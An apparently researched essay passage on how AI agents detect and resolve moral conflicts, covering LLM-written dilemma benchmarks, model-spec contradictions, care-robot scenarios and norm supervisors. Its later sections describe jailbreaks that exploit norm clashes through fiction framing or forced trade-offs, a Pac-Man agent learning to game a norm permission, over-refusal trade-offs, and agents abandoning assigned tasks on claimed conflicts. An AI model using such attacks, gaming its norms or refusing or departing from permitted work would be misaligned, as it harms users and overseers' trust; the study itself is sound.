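Test designers increasingly ask language models to write their cases, and some of the "dilemmas" the models produce aren't conflicts. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, measured how often this happens. They had a language model extract 185 candidate dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and write each one as a premise and two duties in logical notation. A candidate passed as a moral conflict if a solver found that each duty was consistent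 with the premise but that the premise and both duties could not all be true together. Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also checked 130 dilemmas that a model had invented without drawing on a novel. In 20 of them (15%), the two duties were compatible, and in 8 others one duty was impossible by itself. A benchmark that included the compatible cases without checking them would treat an agent as facing a dilemma when it could meet both duties.

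But the solver checks only the logical version that the model wrote. In 7 of the 20 compatible cases the premise was empty, so the model may have left out the fact that made the duties incompatible. The model can also make the opposite mistake and add a premise that creates a false conflict. In *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean is living under a false name when a court is about to convict another man in his place. He ought to give himself up, but he has also promised a dying woman, Fantine, to fetch her daughter. The premise that a man under arrest can't fetch anyone would make these duties conflict. In the novel he gives himself up, later escapes and fetches the child, though only after Fantine has died. Whether the duties conflict depends on whether he had to fetch the child in time for her mother to see her, and the solver can't take that deadline into account if the premise omits it.

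De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used the 156 dilemmas to train a small language model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral questions. For each dilemma the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned moral theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared them in pairs, and training rewarded the arguments that it had judged better. They tested the model before and after on collections of cases that it hadn't trained on:

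| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Recognises an ambiguous case as ambiguous | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| Gives advice indirectly | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the way the user has framed the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever side is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

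The model became more decisive, and its verdicts depended less on the order of the options. But it became no better at resisting the narrator's point of view, slightly worse at fables, and more willing to accept the user's framing. This last change could matter for detecting conflicts, because a model that accepts the user's framing doesn't check whether the duties actually conflict. It would accept that there is a conflict when a user writes "I can't do both, so which should I drop?", and that there is none when a user mentions only one duty.

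The row on ambiguity is the study's closest measure of detection. Even after training, the model recognised fewer than one in five ambiguous cases, and it called only 3 of 587 clear ones irresolvable. A case can be ambiguous without containing a conflict, but on this measure the model missed many more cases than it wrongly flagged. Without any training, putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt made the verdicts even steadier, but it also raised the number of clear cases that the model called irresolvable from 5 to 32. Randomly chosen examples raised it to 103. Prompting had a similar side effect in the study of conflicting instructions.

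Every dilemma in the training set had passed the solver, so the model never practised on a case where the two duties were compatible and had no opportunity to learn the difference. After training, it used "must" and "should" much more often and "because", "though" and "even if" less often, so readers had fewer signs that another duty had been overridden. These results come from one small model, with one training run per version of the method, and no person assessed the arguments.

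The 101 invented dilemmas that passed the solver's check and the 20 it rejected because their duties were compatible could together provide most of what a test of conflict detection needs, once people have confirmed that the logic matches the stories.

### Contradictions in developers' guidelines

Many of a language model's obligations come from a document in which its developer describes how it should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) explains that each section of the Model Spec has a level of authority, from "root" at the top through "system", "developer" and "user" down to "guideline", and that principles from a higher level take precedence. Like the priorities in a default theory, this order can determine which of two conflicting principles a model follows, but it doesn't make it possible to follow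 both. Two principles at the same level may also conflict, and the order doesn't determine which of them to follow.

The Model Spec is in ordinary English, so a solver can't check it directly. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for contradictions by having language models write requests in which two values call for different responses. They used 150,000 random pairs from a list of over 3,000 values. In one request, a manager who is about to address the board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Unlike the pesticide dealer, the manager doesn't mention a dilemma. The final collection contains more than 410,000 requests.

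Twelve models answered each request. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values, and Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. They took samples of 1,000 requests and had three models judge whether the answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. An answer failed if most judges found it non-compliant or couldn't tell.

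| Sample | At least one of five answers fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When five very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that complies. Zhang and colleagues examined some of these requests and found conflicting principles. For example, the Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions but also restricts help that could be dangerous. If a request could come from a researcher or someone planning harm, refusing breaches the first principle and answering breaches the second.

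However, five failed answers don't prove a contradiction, because a sixth might have complied. Similarly, a planner that finds no solution within its limit hasn't shown that none exists. In the example, a model could perhaps give general information and leave out the dangerous details. To confirm a contradiction, reviewers could try to write an answer that every judge accepts, and record it only if they fail and can explain why any other answer would fail too.

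The count also depends heavily on how strictly the judges read the Model Spec. Among the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five answers failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, and in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the result because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate. The judges applied different satisfaction criteria to the same sentence of the Model Spec, so helping this parent conflicts with being accurate under Claude's criterion but not under o3's.

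Searching for disagreement between models can also miss conflicts. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, the refusal follows the principle of factual accuracy but breaches the principle that models should present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion. It is debatable whether the second principle covers vaccine safety. But if the two principles do conflict here, a search for disagreement alone would miss it, because all five models responded in the same way. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends using judges from different companies for a similar reason. Models from one family share biases, so their agreement isn't evidence that a rule is clear.

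Disagreement can also arise where no principles conflict. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes earlier work by Buyl and colleagues, who separate cases where all the relevant principles support the same answer, cases where at least two disagree, and cases where no principle matters much. When no principle applies, models may give different answers simply because they have no guidance. Buyl and colleagues even found disagreement among annotators when all the principles supported the same answer. A high disagreement score is therefore a good reason to reread a passage, but it does not show how many conflicts the passage contains.

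### Facts that nobody points out

All these experiments give the model the relevant material in a few sentences. An assistant in a care home would have to pick out two facts from a long record of the day. Zhu and Lazar mention several studies suggesting that this could go wrong. They report that Kilov and colleagues (2025) found models' moral reasoning at or above human level under favourable conditions, but also that morally irrelevant factors can shift the models' judgements. Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that incidental emotional details shifted judgements by more than 30% even in clear cases. Both results concern models' verdicts, and a model can overlook a duty without its verdict changing.

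To test this skill, often called *moral sensitivity*, a researcher could present each matched pair in two ways. In the short version, the researcher states both duties and asks whether the robot can meet both. In the long version, they put the nurse's arrival time and the deadline for the medicine among forty routine entries, and ask the model only to plan the next half hour. If a model finds 90% of the conflicts in the short version and 50% in the long one, it can evidently work out that two duties are incompatible but often fails to notice that they apply, so a better planner wouldn't help much.

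The experiments described here also don't cover agents that meet a conflict partway through a task. In the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the language models that did badly at recognising impossible planning tasks had all the facts from the start. In the care home, the robot might already be sitting with the patient who fell when a message arrives at 8:03 saying that the nurse will come at 8:08 or, in another version of the case, at 8:12. A test should record when the conflict first follows from what the robot knows, when the robot reports it, and when it becomes too late for anyone to help. In the 8:12 version, the conflict follows at 8:03. If a colleague needs four minutes to collect and deliver the medicine, the robot has to report the conflict by 8:06. A robot that first reports it at 8:11 has detected it correctly but too late for the colleague to help, and a test that recorded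 only detection would count this as a success.

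## What the agent should do once it has found a conflict

In the care home, the robot learns at 8:03 that the nurse won't reach the fallen patient until 8:12. It therefore can't both stay until then and deliver another patient's medicine by 8:10, since she is a minute's walk away. The robot can recognise this conflict without knowing what to do next, so its designers have to choose a response in advance.

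### Five responses to one conflict

The robot could follow a priority it has learned, pick a duty at random, choose the action with the least serious total breach, ask a person, or hold still. To compare breaches, suppose that each minute the fallen patient spends alone counts as 1 point and each minute the medicine is late counts as 2. If the robot leaves at 8:09, it can deliver the medicine at 8:10 and be back at 8:11, leaving the patient alone for two minutes, for a total of 2 points. If it stays until 8:12, it delivers the medicine at 8:13, three minutes late, for a total of 6.

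| Response | What the robot does | What it breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a learned priority for staying | stays until 8:12, delivers at 8:13 | the medicine is 3 minutes late |
| Choose a duty at random | stays, or leaves in time to deliver at 8:10 | one duty or the other |
| Minimise weighted breaches | leaves at 8:09, returns at 8:11 | the fallen patient is alone for 2 minutes |
| Ask a person | asks the staff at 8:03 and follows the answer | possibly nothing, if a colleague takes the medicine |
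| Hold still | stays until someone gives it an instruction | the medicine is late, perhaps by hours |

If a minute alone counted as 4 points instead of 1, leaving would cost 8 points and the weighing robot would stay too.

### Learning which duty comes first

A fixed priority makes a robot easy to predict, and the robot can explain its choice in a sentence. But someone has to supply the priority, and Baum and colleagues leave this to the *moral judge*, a person or program that objects when the robot does wrong. Suppose the robot on the bridge has no priority and happens to wait. The judge objects that it should have carried out a rescue because someone was drowning. The robot then ranks Rescue above every rule it was acting on, in this case Wait.

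The judge only has to object to one action and give a reason, not write out a moral theory. But a single objection settles every later clash between the two rules, even those the judge would have decided the other way. It can also affect rules that nobody mentioned. If the robot was also acting on a rule to drive slowly near people, Rescue now outranks that rule as well.

Judges may also disagree. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback can be inconsistent and leave the problem to later research, but their procedure handles disagreement badly. Suppose a second judge sees the robot push a man off the bridge during a rescue and objects that it should have waited. The robot then ranks Wait above Rescue while still ranking Rescue above Wait. Each rule defeats the other, so neither is binding, and the robot concludes that it has no moral obligation in that situation and may carry on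 with its delivery. A robot should reject any correction that creates such a circle and ask the judges to settle the disagreement.

Another option is to collect the disagreements beforehand. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on an earlier architecture called Jiminy, which takes arguments and preferences from several stakeholders, such as the user, law enforcement and the manufacturer. Jiminy works out which actions the agent may take and resolves dilemmas in which no action complies with every norm. Somebody has to supply the arguments, although Alcaraz adds an algorithm for extracting them automatically.

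### Choosing at random

When two duties are equally important, a random choice gives everyone who depends on the robot an equal chance, and designers don't have to invent numbers to rank the duties. In an agent that is still learning, however, a missing priority may only mean that nobody has taught it one. If a new robot chose randomly whenever it lacked a priority, it could return a library book instead of rescuing a child. Random choice is defensible only where people have judged the duties to be equal.

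The robot should also stick to its choice until the facts change. Baum and colleagues' algorithm instead draws again at every step. Suppose a person is drowning three squares to the west and an animal three squares to the east, and the robot has separate, unranked rules for rescuing each. It goes straight to one of them only if its first three draws agree, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it turns back at least once and may reach neither in time.

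### Weighing the breaches

Weighting obligations, unlike ranking them, lets the agent take account of how likely a breach is and how long it would last. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum-cleaning robot can suspend a norm for one step, for a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The weights are 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting someone who is speaking, 200 for not being damaged, and 40,000 for not letting a human be injured. Penalties shrink by 1% with each step into the future.

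In one scenario there is broken glass in a room that a human enters with probability 0.125 at each step. Leaving the glass for a single step costs 1 + 0.125 × 40,000, or 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot and costs 200, so the robot vacuums. In another scenario the robot can warn the human, who is probably still on the phone. Warning her and then leaving the glass for ever costs:

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

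This is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass where it is.

The 100 in that sum is the penalty for a room that stays dirty forever, and it is finite only because later penalties shrink. If they shrank by 0.5% per step instead of 1%, it would be 200, the total would be about 204, and the robot would damage itself by vacuuming, even though its duties and their weights had not changed. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable. The time and memory their method needs also grow exponentially with the number of norms.

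*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues) describes a program that checks a learning agent's possible actions against a set of norms as the agent works. The supervisor blocks forbidden actions, but if every action is forbidden, it looks for the lesser evil without using weights. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) explains how. For each action, the supervisor assumes that the agent must take it, counts the norms that then apply and subtracts the number that the action defeats. The agent may choose any action with the highest score.

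The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicting commands in the Vedas and preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. The score takes little time to compute, but it treats every norm as equally important, so an action that injures someone could score better than one that breaks a promise and exceeds a speed limit. Designers would have to add priorities or weights to prevent this.

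Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player earns points by eating ghosts, and added a norm against eating them. Over 1,000 games, an agent trained to eat ghosts ate about 1.7 per game without the supervisor and 0.04 with it. It won 91% of its games either way. In nearly all the cases where it still ate a ghost under the supervisor, two ghosts had trapped it and every available move risked eating one.

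### Holding still, or asking a person

Waiting usually leaves other options open, but it is safe only if nothing gets worse in the meantime. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* describes a case where waiting is plainly wrong. GRACE divides an AI system into three parts. A moral module uses rules like Horty's to determine which kinds of action are permissible. A decision module, which could be a language model, chooses a particular action. A guard blocks the action if it isn't of a permitted kind. A moral advisor outside the system, such as a person or an expert committee, corrects it afterwards.

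In the example, a patient tells an AI therapist that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The only rule that applies protects private information, including his location, so the system does nothing. The advisor objects that the system should have reported the danger, and the moral module adds a rule requiring this, which outranks the privacy rule. The system had followed all the rules it had, and the correction may come too late for this patient.

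In a later version, the patient also asks the system not to intervene. A rule about following patients' wishes now conflicts with the new rule, and neither has priority. GRACE's moral module passes on both options as permissible without consulting the advisor, and the decision module chooses between them, perhaps by estimating the real risk to the patient or the effect on its own goals. This undermines the purpose of the design, which is to keep moral reasoning separate from the pursuit of goals and open to inspection. If a language model makes the hardest choices, they are as opaque as they were without GRACE. It would be better to send the conflict to a person and report the danger if nobody answers in time.

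Asking delays the robot least when it can meanwhile do something that every plan requires. In the care home, the robot stays with the fallen patient until 8:09 under both plans, so it can ask at 8:03 without delaying either. Its message should give the options, the deadline for an answer and what it will do if none comes. If the detector raises many false alarms, the staff will learn to ignore the robot's messages.

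An agent may also stop when its designers did not intend it to. When Neufeld and colleagues told Pac-Man to avoid the pellets that make ghosts edible, it ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. One reason was that its trained policy kept recommending a forbidden move. When the supervisor removed that move, the next best was sometimes to stop, so Pac-Man stood still until the situation changed or a ghost caught it. Neufeld therefore uses the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent, so that the policy itself learns to avoid violations (*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, 2022). Neufeld later adds a technique that counts violations (*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, 2024).

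### Departing from an assigned task

A robot that someone has sent on a job also owes something to that person. In *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo ask when moral considerations justify leaving the job, and compare five agents in a simulated search and rescue. The world is a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims, five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells and a safe haven. A user assigns one victim to the agent, which has to pick up each victim within 45 time units and can carry two at once. Entering a hazard zone breaks a norm. The agents share the same planner and differ only in when they change their plans:

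- The *amoral* agent drives to the assigned victim and ignores hazards and other victims.
- The *utilitarian* agent makes a detour to another victim within five cells if this raises its score.
- The *deontic* agent makes no detours for other victims but avoids hazards.
- The *utilitarian-deontic* agent makes detours and avoids hazards.
- The *dutiful* agent does the same, but makes at most one detour, and only if it can still rescue the assigned victim in time.

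Each agent went through the same 1,000 random scenarios twice. In one version, every step into a hazard took five extra time units. The table gives the results for the other version, in which these steps took no extra time.

| Agent | Completed the assigned rescue | Entered hazard zones |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 100% | yes |
| Utilitarian | 63.3% | yes |
| Deontic | 81.1% | never |
| Utilitarian-deontic | 50.7% | never |
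| Dutiful | 81.1% | never |

The dutiful agent rescued 1.54 victims per scenario on average, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. When hazards also caused delays, the amoral agent completed only 72.6% of its assigned rescues, because its direct routes were often slower. The deontic and dutiful agents stayed at about 81%. The utilitarian agent completed the fewest assigned rescues, broke the norm most often and took longest, while the dutiful agent again rescued the most people.

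Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate ingredient of good rebellion, and that it can improve rescues as well as reliability. But the comparison is unfair to utilitarian reasoning, because the agent calculates its score only up to the moment it picks up the extra victim. The score adds 50 points for a victim on board and subtracts 100 for a death and 1 for each unit of time, so a detour of four cells gains 46 points even if it causes the assigned victim to die soon afterwards. An agent that looked ahead to the end of the mission would have counted that death. This probably explains how the dutiful agent, despite its extra restriction, rescued more people than an agent that was supposed to maximise rescues.

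The deontic and dutiful agents never entered a hazard zone, so they couldn't fetch victims who were inside one. The zones cover up to a fifth of the grid. If the victims' positions are random, those inside the zones would account for most of the 19% of assigned rescues that these agents failed to complete. Their norm against entering hazards always took priority over the duty to rescue, and the study didn't count the resulting deaths as violations.

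The dutiful agent's rule is a conflict test. Before each detour, it checks whether it can help the other victim and still complete its task. It helps if there is no conflict, and otherwise continues with the task. So it never abandons its task for another victim, even if it could save two people by giving up one. That may be right when the task is itself a rescue and nobody else is coming. But it would be a terrible rule for the delivery robot, which would leave someone to drown if stopping made the parcel late. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that other domains need their own rules, and such rules would have to compare the importance of the task with that of the competing duty.

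An agent with permission to leave its task is harder to predict. A dispatcher who sends the utilitarian-deontic agent to a victim can't tell whether it will get there, because that depends on who is lying near its route. If she relies on it, she won't send anyone else. Obedience doesn't guarantee a predictable result either, since the amoral agent lost more than a quarter of its assigned victims when hazards slowed it down. Hardly anyone wants a delivery robot that drives past a drowning person. Unpredictability is a stronger objection if the agent's detector is unreliable, because every false alarm could lead it to abandon a task.

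Permission to depart from a norm can also give a learning agent the wrong incentive. Alcaraz uses the term *norm avoidance* for agents that learn to game their norms. Neufeld and colleagues saw something similar when they let Pac-Man eat ghosts freely for the rest of a game once it had been forced to eat one. In 1,000 games it ate 97 ghosts, 55 in violation of the norm and 42 as a direct result of the permission. Under the plain norm it ate about 43, all of them violations. They think the extra points taught it to get into situations where it had to eat a ghost, but the rise in violations is small enough to be chance.

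The agent's permission to leave a task should therefore end when the conflict ends. Designers can also publish a short list of the duties that justify leaving. They can have the agent tell the dispatcher as soon as it leaves a task, so that she can still send someone else.

### What to record and whom to tell

Whatever the robot does, people will later need to check whether it was right. In the care home, a useful record would contain:

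| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Duties that clashed | stay with the fallen patient; deliver the medicine |
| What counted as meeting them | the patient is never alone before the nurse arrives; delivery by 8:10 |
| Facts the robot relied on | nurse due at 8:12; walk takes one minute; no colleague answered |
| How it chose | priority for staying, set by the head nurse |
| Duty it breached | medicine delivered at 8:13 |
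| What is still owed | an explanation to the patient; a check on the timing of her next dose |

The second row matters because a different satisfaction criterion might have removed the conflict.

The robot should save each entry at the time rather than reconstruct it later. At every step, Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot chooses again which norms to regard as suspended in the past, in order to keep the total penalty low. This is sensible for planning, but it would make a poor record, because the robot's account of which duty it breached could change.

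Good records also help designers prevent conflicts. Neufeld and colleagues had their supervisor save the positions and possible actions whenever it found no compliant move, and from these records they discovered that ghosts were trapping Pac-Man. A record should include both what the agent expected and what happened. In one test, Pac-Man ate a forbidden ghost that became edible only after Pac-Man had chosen its move, so it hadn't knowingly broken its norms.

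The robot should tell the patient before 8:10 that her medicine will be late. She doesn't need to know who fell. The robot's duty to explain itself can conflict with its duty of confidentiality, so it should keep the full record separate from the message to the patient.

### What the robot still owes

*Moral remainder* is what an agent still owes after breaching an obligation in a conflict, such as an explanation, an apology or repair. A woman who misses lunch with a friend to help an accident victim does the right thing, but she still owes her friend an explanation. An agent can therefore have a moral remainder even if no one did wrong and even if genuine dilemmas don't exist.

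Many designs don't give the agent a new duty when it fails to meet an obligation. When Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot suspends a norm, it incurs a penalty and then keeps tracking the norm as if that step hadn't happened. Similarly, a robot whose only obligation is to "wait or rescue" has fully met it by rescuing, so it has no further duty because it didn't wait.

A *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which comes into force when an agent breaches another obligation, can fill part of this gap. Neufeld and colleagues gave Pac-Man the rule that if it eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. In a situation where every move was forbidden, this rule narrowed the supervisor's advice to stopping. The rule governs how the agent commits the breach, but designers can use the same form to specify what it must do afterwards, such as "if the medicine is late, tell the nurse and ask whether to move the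 next dose". Neufeld and colleagues argue that linear temporal logic can't properly express an obligation that compensates for a violation, so designers who specify duties in that logic will need another way to represent such obligations.

A machine can carry out these duties, so to that extent the concept of remainder applies to it. Nothing in these systems corresponds to remorse, so a robot that told the patient it felt terrible would be misleading her. It can tell her what happened and why, but an apology that accepts responsibility has to come from someone who can take that responsibility. The robot can't, because it can't pay compensation or hire staff, and it didn't choose its own priorities.

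The operators are responsible for those parts of the remainder, even if the robot made the best choice open to it at 8:03. They can meet these obligations only if they see the robot's record. If the same conflict recurs every Tuesday because only one nurse works that shift, the hospital owes its patients a change to the rota as well as an apology.

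## Whether an unnoticed conflict is a safety problem

A robot can only respond to a conflict that it has noticed. If the care robot misses the conflict at 8:03, it won't ask for help, record a breach or tell the patient that her medicine will be late. It may still stay with the fallen patient until 8:12 and deliver the medicine at 8:13, as a robot with a working detector would have done. The two robots then move in the same way, so anyone who thinks one is less safe has to point to some other difference.

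### How a missed conflict does harm

One difference is that other people can help if the agent reports the conflict. A report by 8:06 would have left a colleague enough time to deliver the medicine. Without a report, nobody looks for this solution. Dargasz describes a similar case with two robots. One can reach a drowning person only by pushing someone off the bridge, while the other has a clear path. She suggests that the robots coordinate so that the second carries out the rescue. But the first robot has no reason to hand over the rescue unless it notices that its duties conflict.

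A missed conflict also prevents human oversight. Suppose the hospital has told the robot to ask a person whenever its duties conflict. If the robot never detects a conflict, it never asks, and as far as it can tell, it is following the instruction. A supervisor who counts its questions can't tell whether it missed conflicts or had none.

The robot's account of its conduct will also be wrong. Like the robot that counts waiting at the bridge as part of a rescue, it may report that it met every duty when the people affected would disagree. The hospital then sees no reason to apologise to the patient, check the timing of her next dose or change the rota.

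Agents that learn from correction depend on someone else to notice the conflicts they miss. In the design that *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* describes, the moral advisor gives feedback only when it judges that the agent has acted wrongly, and it usually sees only part of the situation. If the agent and the advisor both miss a conflict, the agent will do the same thing next time. The paper also warns of a "flattening problem" when designers merge an agent's goals and norms into a single policy. People can then no longer hold anyone accountable for a decision or contest it, because they can't tell which consideration the agent set aside. The paper bases this argument on the structure of such agents and leaves empirical tests to future work.

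### Exploiting a clash of norms

In the cases so far, the conflict arises by accident. Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that people can also create conflicts on purpose to make a language model do something harmful.

Developers generally want their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. These norms clash when, for example, a helpful answer would also be dangerous. (Not all of these clashes are moral conflicts, because being useful to a customer isn't always a moral duty.) Developers teach the norms mainly by *preference fine-tuning*, in which people or other models compare possible answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Millière's argument runs roughly as follows:

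1. In some situations, the norms conflict.
2. Preference fine-tuning teaches a model how to respond to particular kinds of request. It doesn't teach the model to weigh one norm against another.
3. So when an unfamiliar request brings two norms into conflict, the model follows whichever one the wording makes more prominent.
4. An attacker chooses the wording.
5. So an attacker can often choose which norm the model breaks.

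He calls this *shallow alignment*. Developers can train a model to resist each attack they discover, but this protects it only against similar attacks, so they can defend against a new kind only after discovering it.

For the second step, he cites research finding that this kind of training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answers to sensitive requests. Other researchers found that a small amount of further training, even on harmless examples, can bring the unwanted behaviour back. This is good evidence that the training leaves the underlying abilities in place, but weaker evidence that the model can't weigh norms, since a model that can weigh them might still lose that habit with more training.

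An attacker can exploit a conflict between an agent's norms in two ways. The first is to force a trade-off and make refusing seem to have bad consequences. The agent may then recognise both norms and still follow the wrong one. The second is to make one norm seem irrelevant, for instance by presenting the exchange as fiction. Only this second method depends on the agent failing to recognise the conflict.

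Millière argues against the explanation that these models simply fail to see that the attacker's story is absurd, because some successful attacks use plausible stories and models can usually point out an implausible one when asked. Similarly, the models that He and colleagues tested often recognised conflicts between writing instructions when asked, but rarely mentioned them otherwise.

People fall for such tricks too. An employee may break a security rule to help a caller who claims to be a colleague locked out of a system just before a deadline. Hurry, stress and a heavy workload make this more likely. But the employee can stop and ask what would happen if she refused, or whether she could help without breaking the rule. Millière thinks this ability to deliberate explains why people resist manipulation better than language models do. It may be only part of the explanation, because the employee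 can also ring the colleague back or walk over to his desk, while a model that has only the text of a conversation can do neither.

#### Noticing without acting

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Millière tried several attacks on one of them, DeepSeek R1. In some of the successful attacks, the written reasoning included a safety concern, but the model still gave a harmful answer. The reasoning could also contain harmful material that the final answer left out.

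He therefore holds that, to deliberate genuinely, a system must detect conflicts reliably even in new contexts, judge how much each norm matters in the case at hand, resolve the conflict by weighing the norms, and act on the result. In these examples, R1 had at least partly noticed the problem and failed to act on it, so they are better evidence that noticing a conflict isn't enough than that unnoticed conflicts are the main danger. A conflict detector improves safety only if its warnings affect the agent or someone reads them.

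His examples, from early 2025, show that the attacks could work. They don't show how often the attacks succeeded or how vulnerable later models are.

The argument also needs a qualification when the attacker is lying. If someone invents an emergency, the duty to help doesn't apply, so there is no real conflict. A detector that treated the story as true would raise a false alarm, and the agent might then resolve the imaginary conflict in the attacker's favour. A model that was better at finding conflicts but checked claims no more carefully could even be easier to exploit. To resist the attack, it would also have to check the claims that seem to create the duty. Millière is right, though, that checking them isn't always enough, because a harmful request can come with a true story.

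#### Replies to the argument

Millière considers three objections. One is that developers could protect a model without teaching it to deliberate, by interrupting the internal activity associated with harmful answers. He answers that attackers can get around these defences, and that the defences make models refuse many more harmless requests.

Another objection is that people can deliberate and still get fooled. He answers that people are fooled mostly when time pressure or mental overload keeps them from deliberating, and that AI systems don't have these limits. This is plausible for a chat assistant, but a robot may have only two minutes to call for help after a fall, and its planner can run out of time or memory.

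The third objection is that deliberation wouldn't stop every attack. He agrees, but says the attacks it would miss are generally easier to stop. For instance, a separate filter can catch an attack that relies on meaningless strings of text.

His proposal also has some experimental support. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. In early results with o1, it reduced both the share of harmful requests the model answered and the share of legitimate requests it refused. This suggests that the model had become better at telling the two apart, because a model that had only become more cautious would have refused more legitimate requests. However, on one benchmark, the most effective attacks still succeeded against o1 28% of the time.

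### Reasons to worry less

An agent can behave well without representing conflicts. Dargasz's multi-objective agent has no conflict detector, but in its original world it rescued everyone who fell in and pushed nobody, so a detector would not have improved its behaviour there.

This reassurance holds only while the world stays the same. Dargasz trained another agent of this kind in a world with two bridges, where a man stood permanently on the left one. It made all 1,000 deliveries and pushed nobody. When she moved the man to the right bridge, the same agent made only 477 deliveries in 1,000 episodes and pushed people into the water 195 times. It had no detector that could have warned anyone. Her reason-based agent does have one, but after the same change it pushed more people and gave no warning either. A detector therefore does not guarantee a warning, and for both kinds of agent, good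 behaviour in one world is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

#### Needless refusals and paralysis

A more sensitive detector may do more harm through false alarms than it prevents by finding more conflicts. In the example with 1,000 cases, the detector found 36 of the 40 conflicts and raised 48 false alarms. Suppose a more sensitive version would find 39 conflicts but raise 200 false alarms. It would find three more conflicts and raise 152 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing a conflict is more than about 50 times as bad as raising a false alarm. That may be true if the missed conflicts involve people who are drowning, but it is unlikely if they involve library books.

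How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the agent does next. If it refuses or stops at every alarm, 200 false alarms are a serious problem. If it sends someone a short question and meanwhile continues with the steps that every plan requires, they may take a few minutes of that person's attention. Designers can therefore use a fairly sensitive detector as long as an alarm doesn't automatically stop the agent and the questions stay rare enough for people to read them.

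Agents can also get stuck without detecting any conflict. In another of Dargasz's experiments, a man stood permanently on the left bridge, and a delivery policy trained without the shield that prevents pushing learned to cross by pushing him. When she switched the shield on, the robot kept trying to enter the left bridge and was blocked each time. It made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes from the same starting point. She then trained a policy with the shield already on, and the robot used the right bridge and delivered every time. The first robot could have met both duties by taking that route, but it had not learned what to do after the shield blocked a move. An agent that stops whenever it finds a conflict also needs training in what to do next.

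#### Conflicts as excuses

If an agent may leave its task when duties conflict, it can do so whenever it reports a conflict, so a false alarm can directly cause harm. All 44 of the reason-based agent's pushes in its original world followed reports of a conflict, and some of those pushes were probably avoidable. A user might also invent a competing duty to get an agent to abandon its instructions.

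The remedy is to require evidence for the agent's claim that its duties conflict. If the agent keeps a full record of the conflict, someone else can check whether there was a plan that met every duty. An agent without a conflict detector can also depart from its instructions, but it leaves no claim to check. In an emergency there may be no time to check the claim before the agent acts, so the designers have to set limits on such departures in advance.

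#### A correct verdict

Those who deny that genuine dilemmas exist have a more philosophical reason not to worry about unnoticed conflicts. If every conflict has a right answer, an agent that always finds it does what it ought to do, all things considered. It may then seem not to matter whether the agent also notices that it overrode a weaker duty.

But whether a verdict is correct depends on the options the agent considered. Staying with the fallen patient until 8:12 without telling anyone is right only if no colleague can deliver the medicine. If one can, the robot should stay and ask that colleague to deliver it. An agent that doesn't notice the conflict has little reason to look for this option.

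A correct verdict also leaves a moral remainder. For example, the woman owes her friend an explanation for missing lunch. The argument about exploitation does not depend on any conflict being irresolvable, since Millière accepts that reasoning can typically resolve moral conflicts.

The objection does show that not every agent needs a separate conflict detector. An agent that considered every option, chose correctly and gave an explanation to everyone who was owed one would lose nothing without a detector. But to give those explanations, it would have to keep track of which duties it had failed to meet and why, which is most of what a conflict detector does.

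### 438 pushes and no reported conflict

One of Dargasz's experiments, set in the world with two bridges and a man who never moves, looks like a case of missed conflicts. The robot's shield used a *guard network* to estimate the risk of a push. While the man stood on the left bridge, the guard network learned that stepping onto it was dangerous. The delivery policy trained with the shield on, so it learned to cross by the right bridge.

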